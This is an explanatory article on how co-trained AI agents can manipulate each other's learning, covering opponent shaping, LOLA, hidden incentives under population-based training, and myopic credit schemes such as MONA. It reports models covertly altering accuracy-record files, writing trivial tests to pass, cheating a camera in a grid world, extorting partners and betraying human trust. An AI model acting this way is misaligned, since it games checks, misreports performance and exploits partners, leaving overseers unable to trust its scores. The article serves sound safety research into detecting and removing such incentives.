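# How AI agents trained together can manipulate each other's learning

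## What it means for one learning agent to manipulate another's learning

Developers often train AI agents together. For example, two copies of a model may play a game against each other, or one model may write problems that another learns to solve. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) describes training for a system of language-model agents that hold different roles and pass messages to one another. In such co-training, each agent learns partly from the others' behaviour. An agent can then raise its reward, the number that training pushes it to increase, by doing its task better, by changing what a partner learns, or by distorting the score used to judge either of them.

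The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course on cooperation among AI systems, describes a game in which two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the friend who prefers Bach gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, the payoffs swap. If they split up, both get nothing. When two learning agents play this game many times, the one that prefers Stravinsky can gain by choosing it every time, because this changes what its partner learns. While the partner is still trying Bach, the first agent earns 0 in rounds where giving way would have earned it 1. But the partner also earns nothing from Bach, so its training moves it towards Stravinsky, and from then on the first agent earns 2 points a round.

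Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent responds to how another agent learns, rather than to how it currently plays. The other agent is called an opponent even if it is a teammate.

### How a learning agent updates

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action it could take. In modern systems the policy is a neural network whose parameters, written θ, determine it completely. The agent receives rewards after acting, and its return is the sum of these rewards over a stretch of play, often with later rewards counting for a little less.

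Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the expected return of agent 1 as $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. It depends on both agents' parameters, since what agent 1 earns depends on what agent 2 does. A policy-gradient update changes agent 1's parameters by a small step in the direction that most increases its own return:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

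Here δ is the size of the step. An agent rarely knows the gradient exactly, so it estimates the gradient from play. It compares the return that followed each action with a baseline, roughly the return it would normally expect from that situation. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than the baseline and less likely if it did worse. The update therefore can't reinforce an action the agent never tries, or take account of rewards that arrive after the stretch of play included in the return.

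Foerster and colleagues call an agent that learns this way a naive learner. It adjusts θ¹ and treats θ² as a fixed part of the world. But agent 2 keeps updating θ², so an action that earned a good return last week may earn a poor one today. Such an environment is called non-stationary, and it often makes training unstable. Akbir, writing on the forum LessWrong, compares the naive learner's mistake to getting wet in a playground without knowing whether the cause is rain or a new child with a water gun. Talking to the child could help, but a naive learner treats the child, like the rain, as something it can't influence.

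### Why naive learners end in mutual defection

The standard test of what this costs is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
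| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, and neither reacts to what the other did before. The agent's average payoff is 1 + 3y − x. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 point whatever the partner does, while the partner's cooperation raises it by 3 points. But a naive learner can't act on the 3y term, because the partner controls y. Each agent's gradient therefore points towards less cooperation, and both end up with a payoff of 1, when they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

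Repeating the game can lead to cooperation, because an agent can respond to its partner's last move. Suppose it cooperates with probability c after the partner has cooperated, and with probability d after the partner has defected. In a long game, the partner loses 1 point immediately for each extra cooperative move and gains 3(c − d) points in the next round. Whenever c − d is larger than one third, the partner's training will push it towards cooperation.

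Reciprocity is hard to learn from a random start. A policy with random starting parameters hardly reacts to the partner's last move, so c − d is close to zero and both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. After that, an agent that cooperates alone earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Akbir describes mutual defection as often "absorbing", meaning that it is very hard for learners to leave.

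Experiments support this. Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised agents learned to defect with high probability even when they could compute their gradients exactly. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Each copy saw the previous round's moves. After training, they averaged 1.00 points each in all five runs, which is the payoff for mutual defection.

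### A definition, and five cases to test it

One agent manipulates another's learning when training has selected its behaviour because of the effect on the partner's updates or reported performance, and that effect goes against the designer's purpose. The definition is this narrow because plenty of behaviour affects what a partner learns without being manipulation. Reported performance is any score, solve rate, verdict or ranking that the training process uses to reward, select or judge an agent.

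A rough test of whether an agent behaves as it does because of the effect on its partner's learning is to hold the partner's parameters fixed and train the agent again. If the behaviour still increases the agent's reward, influence over the partner's learning does not explain it. When the suspicion concerns a score, the equivalent test is to replace the reported score with an accurate measurement and see whether the behaviour persists.

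The definition does not require conscious intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how AI manipulates people and found that existing definitions draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. In their sense, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent if it can be understood as planning around the effect of its behaviour, which they say makes no claim about minds. They also point out that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since a randomly initialised system could behave manipulatively by chance. Asking whether training selected the behaviour excludes such chance cases without requiring a judgement about the system's mental states. Covertness matters for people because hidden influence undermines their autonomy,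 but it matters much less for a gradient update, which cannot notice influence and refuse it. Instead of harm, the definition uses the designer's purpose.

A bluff in poker does not manipulate the other player's learning. It misleads that player about the cards in the current hand, and it would work just as well if the player's parameters never changed again.

When a teacher chooses exercises for a student model, training selects the teacher's behaviour for its effect on the student's updates. This is teaching, because the designer built the teacher to have that effect. It would become manipulation if the teacher's reward no longer matched the student's progress and the teacher began to choose exercises that raised its reward at the expense of that progress.

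An outsider who adds poisoned examples to a training set changes what a model learns, against the designer's wishes. This is an attack, and belongs to computer security, because no training process selected the outsider's behaviour. The same examples would count as manipulation if a co-trained agent had produced them because doing so raised its own reward.

One agent can manipulate another's learning by producing output that is trivially easy to grade. Suppose a designer trains a writer of proofs alongside a checker that marks them right or wrong, and rewards both whenever the checker's mark is correct. The writer can earn that reward by producing only proofs that are obviously sound or obviously broken. The checker's accuracy rises and the designer takes this as a sign of skill, but the checker learns almost nothing about subtle errors. If the designer had only wanted proofs that are easy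 to follow, the same output would be fine.

Finally, a strong chess program may improve its rival just by beating it. Training selected the program's moves because they win games. The rival's improvement is a by-product that works against the program's reward, so the program is not manipulating the rival's learning.

Real experiments can be harder to classify. *The Missing Half* (2026) trained three language models simultaneously on coding tasks, had them compete to be the final winner, and told each one its recorded accuracy. All three covertly altered the files that held the accuracy records. The model that started with the highest accuracy had the lowest risk score for this behaviour, which is consistent with it having the least to gain. The tampering distorted reported performance and clearly went against the purpose of the records. It is less certain that training selected for the tampering,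 because models that know they are in a contest may tamper for that reason alone.

### Four conditions under which training favours it

Training can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. It tends to favour manipulation when four conditions hold at once, and each can fail independently.

The first agent can manipulate its partner's learning only if its behaviour affects the partner's training or score. Suppose a developer trains a poker agent against a frozen copy of last month's model. The agent may find every weakness in that copy, but it cannot change the copy's parameters. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a system with little power to influence people will probably have no incentive to change them.

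The manipulating agent must also gain from changing the other agent's learning. For example, a large model might solve mathematics problems and earn reward from a fixed answer key, while a smaller model trains on its solutions. The large model greatly influences the small one, but nothing the small model does later affects the large model's reward, so the large model's training doesn't favour one kind of influence over another.

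Naive learners usually don't meet the credit condition, which requires the gain to arrive within the return that the agent's own update counts, so that training reinforces the behaviour that caused it. In one version of their experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues also showed one of two naive learners a running tally of the episode's outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still ended at 1.00. The learner's return stopped at the end of each episode, and its partner updated only after that point, so any benefit from the partner's new habits came too late to reinforce the behaviour that had produced them. The tally was also wiped between episodes, so the learner lacked memory of its partner's learning as well as credit for it, and the test does not separate the effects of the two. In a different game, Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to gain an edge, but the edge reversed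 when the researchers changed the partner's starting tendencies. Unlike the naive learners, the study's shaping agents updated only after a partner had gone through several updates.

The last condition is that training must be able to discover the behaviour. An agent that already defects in every round will never produce the run of cooperative moves that might change its partner, so a policy gradient can't reinforce those moves. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence to a local optimum as reasons why a system may fail to pursue an incentive that exists. This barrier is probably lower for language models. They learn from human text that contains a good deal of persuasion and manipulation, so they may not need to discover such behaviour by chance.

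When all four conditions hold, ordinary reward maximisation gives an agent an incentive to steer its partner. Whether the result is manipulation depends on what the designer wanted. The argument doesn't establish how strong this incentive is, and a small stake or a long delay could make it too weak to matter compared with the rest of the reward.

### Why influence over learning is dual-use

A "dual-use" capability can make a group of agents safer or more dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* applies the term to essentially every capability that lets an agent influence others, including their learning.

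In the prisoner's dilemma, the two uses can share the same mechanism and differ in only one number. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects. Then c − d is 1, the partner learns to cooperate, and both earn 3 a round. If the agent instead cooperates only half the time after its partner cooperates, and still never after a defection, the gap is 0.5. That is still above one third, so the partner again learns to cooperate every time, but the agent now averages 3.5 and the partner 1.5. Game theorists call this extortion. The agent takes most of the gains, but the partner still earns more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, so its training keeps it cooperating.

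The forum post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* discusses a similar result with people. In a 2020 experiment, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained agents against a neural network that imitated how human volunteers learn, then tested the agents on real volunteers. An agent with a selfish objective learned to build trust and then betray it, sometimes giving up reward along the way. An agent with a fairness objective guided people towards equal outcomes.

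An agent's behavior depends on its partners as well as its objective. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents that take others' learning into account extort naive learners, but that cooperation emerges in groups containing both kinds of agent.

All this makes manipulation hard to recognise from behaviour alone, so the definition has to mention the designer's purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion, which is cooperation the designer did not want. It also warns that a misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it had strong influence over others, and advises great care in developing such abilities until alignment is solved. Opinions differ on whether training agents together helps or harms safety. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, another forum post, suggests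 that competition between agents could lead to deception and manipulation, as it may have done in human evolution, but also that training agents together could make new safety techniques possible. One commenter replied that honesty also arose among humans who had to deal with one another.

### Where the 2025 report on multi-agent risks places the problem

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of related dangers. The report sorts failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents that share a goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when cooperation is undesirable. It also identifies seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and information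 asymmetries.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has no separate heading for manipulation of learning but covers parts of it in several sections. It lists opponent shaping as a possible remedy for conflict. The section on selection pressures cites an agent that learned to use a shared communication channel to manipulate others, and the section on destabilising dynamics describes how other agents' adaptation can disrupt an agent's learning. The chapter on safety warns that collusion would immediately undermine schemes in which one AI system trains or oversees another.

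The report's definition of conflict also leaves out a shaper's successful exploitation of its partner, however bad the result is for the partner or for whoever trained it. The report defines conflict as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection fits that definition, but the extortionate outcome above, 3.5 against 1.5, does not, because nothing can improve the partner's share without cutting the extorter's.

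The report's statement that nobody had yet really transferred opponent shaping to language-model agents was soon out of date, because Garcia Segura and colleagues did so that October. Its advice on training has held up better. It suggests that development standards could caution against training in multi-agent settings that may reward strategic behaviour and deception. It also describes as largely unanswered the question of whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own absolute performance.

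## When training gives an agent a reason to influence its partner's updates

A developer can usually tell from the training data whether one agent's behaviour enters another's training. It is harder to tell whether the agent gains from the change it causes (the stake condition) and whether its own training reinforces the behaviour that produced the gain (the credit condition). The credit condition is easy to misjudge because a change to the training process can make it hold even if the rewards stay the same.

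*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with learners that alter their own surroundings. Its main example is a news recommender whose goal is to predict which articles users will click. The recommender can become more accurate by predicting better, or by showing articles that drive away the users who are hard to predict. The paper calls the resulting change in users an auto-induced distributional shift, because the learner's own behaviour changes the data it learns from. A co-trained partner can shift in the same way, since its behaviour is part of an agent's data.

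### Incentives that exist but stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed, and pursued, which people often lump together. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

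If some users are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. But if each update depends only on the current click, it doesn't reflect how the audience later changes, and the incentive stays hidden. If the developer runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the most accurate, that selection does respond to the change in audience, so it can reveal the incentive. The recommenders might still not pursue it, perhaps because learning which articles drive which users away is too difficult, or because improving their predictions is easier.

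In co-training, an agent has an incentive to influence its partner's updates when its actions can affect what the partner learns and its own reward depends on what the partner does afterward. The agent can learn from this incentive if its own updates credit its actions with the later rewards they bring by changing the partner. Whether it then pursues the incentive depends largely on whether it discovers behavior that changes the partner in its favor. The naive learners that ended in mutual defection had an incentive to teach their partners to cooperate, but their updates didn't account for how their actions changed their partners' learning.

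### Two tests with a tempting sacrifice

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments to test which algorithms keep such incentives hidden. In each, the learner can do well in the intended way, or it can sacrifice performance now to make its task easier later. The learner passes if it ignores the second option.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step, with no information about either. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second normally has a variance of σ², but it becomes zero if the learner's previous guess for the first number was above 0.5. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step, so it reduces total error over time whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. Gradient descent on the current error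 doesn't account for that later reduction, so it should push the guess back to zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent defected last step** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Agent cooperated last step** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount rate γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one in training, so cooperating increases the total discounted reward if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, which was supposed to exclude future reward from training. They therefore count cooperation as failure, because it means the agent has responded to future reward.

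They trained the predictor with ordinary gradient descent and the game-player with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Both almost always passed.

### How selection across a population reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune the settings of a learning algorithm. It trains many learners in parallel and compares them after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. It then overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The researchers kept the rewards the same and the discount rate at zero.

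Large populations now often failed both tests. Failure was also more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. By then a steady cooperator is benefiting from its own earlier cooperation, so it outscores a steady defector. A larger population is more likely to contain such a cooperator by chance, and selection then copies it.

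Some populations cooperated even with an interval of one step, when selection's time horizon is no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defection, it earns 0.5, and selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. The copy also earns 0.5 on its first step, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector now earns −0.5 because it had just defected. Once every defector has also defected on the previous step, the remaining cooperators outscore them all. Selection favours cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

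Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, a second REINFORCE loop replaced population-based training and adjusted the agent's parameters to increase its total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so optimizing reward over more than one step is enough to reveal the incentive.

The other experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With a discount rate of zero, the estimate is the average reward for that action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −0.5. But an agent that has switched to defection mostly defects after defecting, earning −0.5 each time, which lowers its estimate for defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent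 cooperated most of the time. This failure is more fragile than the one with population-based training, because it required a starting state of cooperation and an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from changes it has made. The developer makes as many copies as there are learners and puts one learner in each. Each learner acts once, collects its reward and moves to the next copy in a fixed rotation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates loses 0.5 and leaves, and the next learner to arrive gets the extra 1. Cooperating now lowers a learner's score and raises a competitor's, so selection works against cooperation. If there are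 more learners than steps between rounds of selection, selection takes place before any learner returns to an environment it has changed.

Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without population-based training. With only ten learners and an interval of one step, though, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

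Context swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. With 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also made the audience and its interests change faster. Adding context swapping had no clear effect on these changes, and without population-based training, context swapping mainly made learning worse.

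Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the copies start with identical users but drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. This explains the poor learning better than it explains why the audience kept changing. Some change was unavoidable, since showing any article increased interest in its topic.

Rotating partners in co-training would probably have the same problem. If agent A moves to a new partner each time its partner is updated, another agent benefits from whatever A taught the old partner. But partners that start as identical copies will learn different habits from different agents, and A will keep meeting partners it does not know how to play with.

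### Tracing the path from an action to a reward

A designer can also look for these incentives before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's reward as points joined by arrows. They define an instrumental control incentive by asking whether the agent's expected reward would change if its decision affected one variable, X, and nothing else. In their notation, there is such an incentive if every optimal policy satisfies

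$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

for some decision d. U is the agent's total reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is what that reward would be if X took the value that d would give it while everything else followed the agent's usual decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control X only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

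For two co-trained agents, A and B, the chain that matters is:

*A's actions → the record B trains on → B's updated parameters → B's later actions → the reward in A's return*

A designer can break this chain by freezing B's parameters, scoring A against a fixed answer key, or ending A's return before B acts with its new parameters. A separate chain may run through B's reported performance, for example when A is rewarded for B's score, and freezing B's parameters doesn't break that one.

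The diagram must cover every process that selects parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma with a discount rate of zero, no chain leads from the agent's action to a later reward used in its own update, so the diagram shows no incentive to cooperate. But population-based training selects parameters using rewards from later steps, and a diagram of that selection would contain the chain. Neither diagram would predict the Q-learning failure, because there the algorithm credited each action with rewards that the previous move had caused.

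Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires a designer to know the causal relationships and can't show how strong an incentive is. It also covers only one decision by one agent. That decision can be A's choice of a whole policy, and B's learning rule can be part of A's environment, so the method fits reasonably well when A faces a naive learner, but less well when both agents respond to each other's learning. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes extending the method to several agents and decisions as an important next step.

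A control incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain. The control-incentive criterion excludes side effects that don't feed back into reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader notion that includes some influence earlier work would call accidental. The narrower notion is better for deciding whether training selected a behaviour because of its effect on a partner, but it misses side effects that can damage the partner just as badly.

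### When credit reaches past a partner's update

The discount rate matters a lot in the game where two friends choose between concerts. Suppose A insists on Stravinsky while its partner goes to Bach for ten rounds, and the partner's next update then moves it to Stravinsky for good. Compared with giving way, A loses 1 point in each of the first ten rounds and gains 1 point in every round after that. With a discount rate of 0.9 per round, the loss is worth about 6.5 points and the gain only 3.5, even if the game never ends. With a rate of 0.99, the loss is about 9.6 and the gain about 90. Insisting becomes better than giving way at a rate of roughly 0.93.

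A rate of zero removes the gain from A's update. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that such short-sighted agents have no incentive to carry out long-term plans, though they may perform worse. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Their method credits each step only with its own reward, but that reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They proved that, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this method gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards.

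In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforced the choice of tests, and the model learned to write correct but trivial ones. With one-step credit and the same reward rules, it earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. Because one model wrote both the tests and the code, the experiment is evidence about how credit assignment affects learning, not about one agent steering another.

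Farquhar and colleagues also describe an intermediate option that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. In a small grid world, longer horizons generally improved performance but also made cheating more common. A cut-off before the partner's next update would exclude the gain from steering that update, whereas a discount rate would only shrink it. If the cut-off is longer than one step, though, rewards beyond it can still shape the agent's later actions, which can affect the rewards it does count.

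Rewarding individual steps does not alone make an agent short-sighted. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that step rewards can preserve the behaviour that maximises the final outcome, provided the actions that earn the most step reward over the whole task are also best for that outcome. In the paper's experiments, models trained on step rewards learned different policies from models trained on final outcomes, and bringing the step rewards closer to the outcome shifted the models' decisions accordingly. A designer who wants an agent to ignore its partner's later behaviour therefore has to check what the step rewards measure.

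Freezing the partner doesn't solve this problem either. When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on what a frozen model would go on to do, the agent learned to exploit that model. The model's parameters never changed, but the agent could still influence its behaviour.

Whether insisting on Stravinsky benefits A also depends on episode length. If A's return is undiscounted but the episode ends after ten rounds, just as the partner updates, insisting only lowers A's return. It raises A's return only if the episode lasts more than 20 rounds, so that the later gain outweighs the losses from the first ten. More frequent partner updates would bring that gain sooner. Researchers train shaper agents on rewards from across many partner updates, which removes this limit.

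The word "episode" can be misleading here. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the natural-looking unit that developers call an episode from the period over which consequences actually affect the model's updates. It gives the example of an agent that can each day either take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent. Calling each day an episode does not determine whether training will favour giving the points away.

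Some recent methods for language-model agents deliberately carry credit from one episode to the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) lets an agent attempt a task several times and gives an action at step t of attempt n this return:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the discounted reward from the rest of the current attempt, and the sum adds the returns from later attempts. The discount factor between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, can range from 0 to 1. When it is above 0, later successes can reinforce exploration in an early attempt. If a learning partner updated between attempts, the same formula would also reinforce early behaviour that made the partner easier to exploit.

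In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent keeps the full record of earlier episodes in its context. With a learning partner, such a record could help an agent work out how the partner responds to training and when to stop trying to steer it. But if each return covers only one episode, training still doesn't favour steering, because memory alone doesn't reward an agent for its effect on later episodes. An agent whose return includes later episodes but who has no memory of earlier ones can learn one fixed policy, such as always choosing Stravinsky, but can't adjust it to the partner's progress.

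Selection across a population can reward an agent for influencing its partner's updates, even if the agent's own updates don't count the gain. Suppose ten copies of A each train with their own partner, and the developer keeps the copies that score highest after many partner updates. A copy that steered its partner early now has an easier partner, so it is more likely to be kept. If all ten copies share one partner, they all benefit from the steering, and the copy that gave up reward to steer falls behind. A developer who trains several pairs of agents and keeps the best pair applies one round of the same selection.

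Selection can also lengthen agents' horizons. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), population-based training adjusted the discount factor of agents learning a team ball game, and the factor rose during training. If a developer lets selection tune the discount factor, agents that start out short-sighted may not stay that way.

When agents share parameters, one update changes both players. In the prisoner's dilemma among naive learners, both players would then cooperate with the same probability x and earn 1 + 2x each, so both would gain from an update towards cooperation. An ordinary policy gradient still moves away from cooperation if it credits each player's actions only with that player's own return. If training instead credits each action with the two players' combined return, the update moves towards cooperation, because cooperating lowers the player's own return by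 1 but raises the partner's by 3.

Other algorithms can reach cooperation in a different way. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes Q-learners that start out always defecting and learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They learn it only if their initial estimates of what their actions are worth are suitably optimistic.

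### Whether a clean test only shows a weak learner

An agent may pass one of these tests only because it is not capable enough to pursue the incentive being tested. Krueger and colleagues kept their environments extremely simple for this reason, so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its algorithm revealed. In their recommendation simulation, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only when the recommenders were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it changed users less, so a test on weak recommenders would have missed the problem.

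Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, ran into the same difficulty when revisiting the grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original researchers' released results, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under one-step credit with a perfect overseer. The agents with one-step credit also did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, so they were clearly capable. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best run again showed no cheating, but the agent completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

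A developer can guard against this by giving the same learner a version of the task that rewards the suspect behaviour immediately. Krueger and colleagues ran variants of their prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation carried no penalty or brought an instant reward. If a learner doesn't cooperate even when cooperation is rewarded at once, its success in the original test means very little. The developer can also check whether the learner ever tried the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that their language models explored the cheating strategies under both kinds of training, and that one-step credit did not reinforce them. Weakness is therefore an unlikely explanation for that result.

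None of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, Heath, or Wu and colleagues included a partner that was learning at the same time. The experiments support the idea that how far credit extends shapes what an agent learns, but applying this to a partner's updates is an inference. Removing an incentive also doesn't rule out the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may still carry out a multi-step plan because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, and testing the learning algorithm alone would not reveal that.

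## How an agent can be trained to steer another's updates

Researchers train shapers in two main ways. The first is to build a prediction of how the partner will update into the shaper's own update rule. The second is to keep an ordinary update rule but let the shaper collect reward across many of the partner's updates, so that it learns from experience how its actions affect the partner's learning.

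### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues wrote the best-known update rule that predicts the partner's response. They named it LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A naive learner raises its return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ against the partner as it is now, whereas a LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take one naive step of its own:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

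Here η is the partner's step size. The LOLA agent tries to raise its return after that step, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$. If the step is small, a straight-line approximation is good enough:

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The added term is large when the partner's step goes in a direction that helps agent 1. Agent 1 has some control over this, because the partner's gradient depends on how agent 1 behaves. Substituting the partner's step and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update:

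$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta \, (\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^\top \, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The term $\delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$ is the naive learner's update. The rest is the shaping term, a product of two quantities. The first, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$, measures how agent 1's return would change if the partner's parameters changed. The second, the cross-derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$, measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would alter the gradient the partner follows. Their product gives the direction in which agent 1 can change its parameters so that the partner's next step most increases agent 1's return. If the cross-derivative is zero, changing agent 1's parameters doesn't affect the partner's gradient, and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

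Strictly, the differentiation produces one more term, because $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ also depends on θ¹. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes anticipating where a partner's step will lead, and choosing what is best there, from shaping the step itself. The extra term accounts for anticipation. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to concentrate on shaping, and later researchers restored it.

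### A worked example

Suppose agent A sets a number x and agent B sets a number y, with these payoffs:

$$V^A = y - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 \qquad\qquad V^B = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y - x)^2 - x$$

A scores more when y is high and loses points for moving x away from zero. B scores best when y matches x, and loses x points whatever it does.

If both are naive learners, A's gradient is −x, so A moves x to zero. B's gradient is x − y, so B moves y toward x. They settle at x = y = 0, and both earn 0.

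Now suppose A uses LOLA and assumes that B learns at a rate of 0.5. A then expects B to change y by 0.5(x − y). A gains 1 point for each unit of y, and raising x by one unit raises B's gradient by one unit, so the cross-derivative is also 1. The shaping term is therefore 0.5, and A's full gradient is 0.5 − x. A settles at x = 0.5 and B follows to y = 0.5. A now earns 0.375 and B earns −0.5.

A could earn even more by committing to a value of x and waiting for B to finish learning. A's update accounts for only one step of B's learning, which takes y halfway to x, so it counts only half a unit of y for each unit of x. But B keeps learning until y equals x, so each unit of x eventually brings a full unit of y. If A waited, its payoff would be x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1. A would then earn 0.5, which game theorists call its Stackelberg value, and B would earn −1.

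If A instead anticipates k steps by B at learning rate η, with x held still throughout, it settles at x = 1 − (1 − η)^k. For η = 0.5 the results are:

| Steps of B that A anticipates | x and y | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive learner) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.469 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.492 | −0.875 |
| Full commitment | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

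Looking one step ahead recovers three quarters of the possible gain here only because B learns very fast. If B's learning rate were 0.1, A would settle at x = 0.1 and earn 0.095, less than a fifth of what it would earn by committing. A would have to look 22 steps ahead to reach x = 0.9. Neural networks usually learn in far smaller steps, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss most of what it could gain by looking further.

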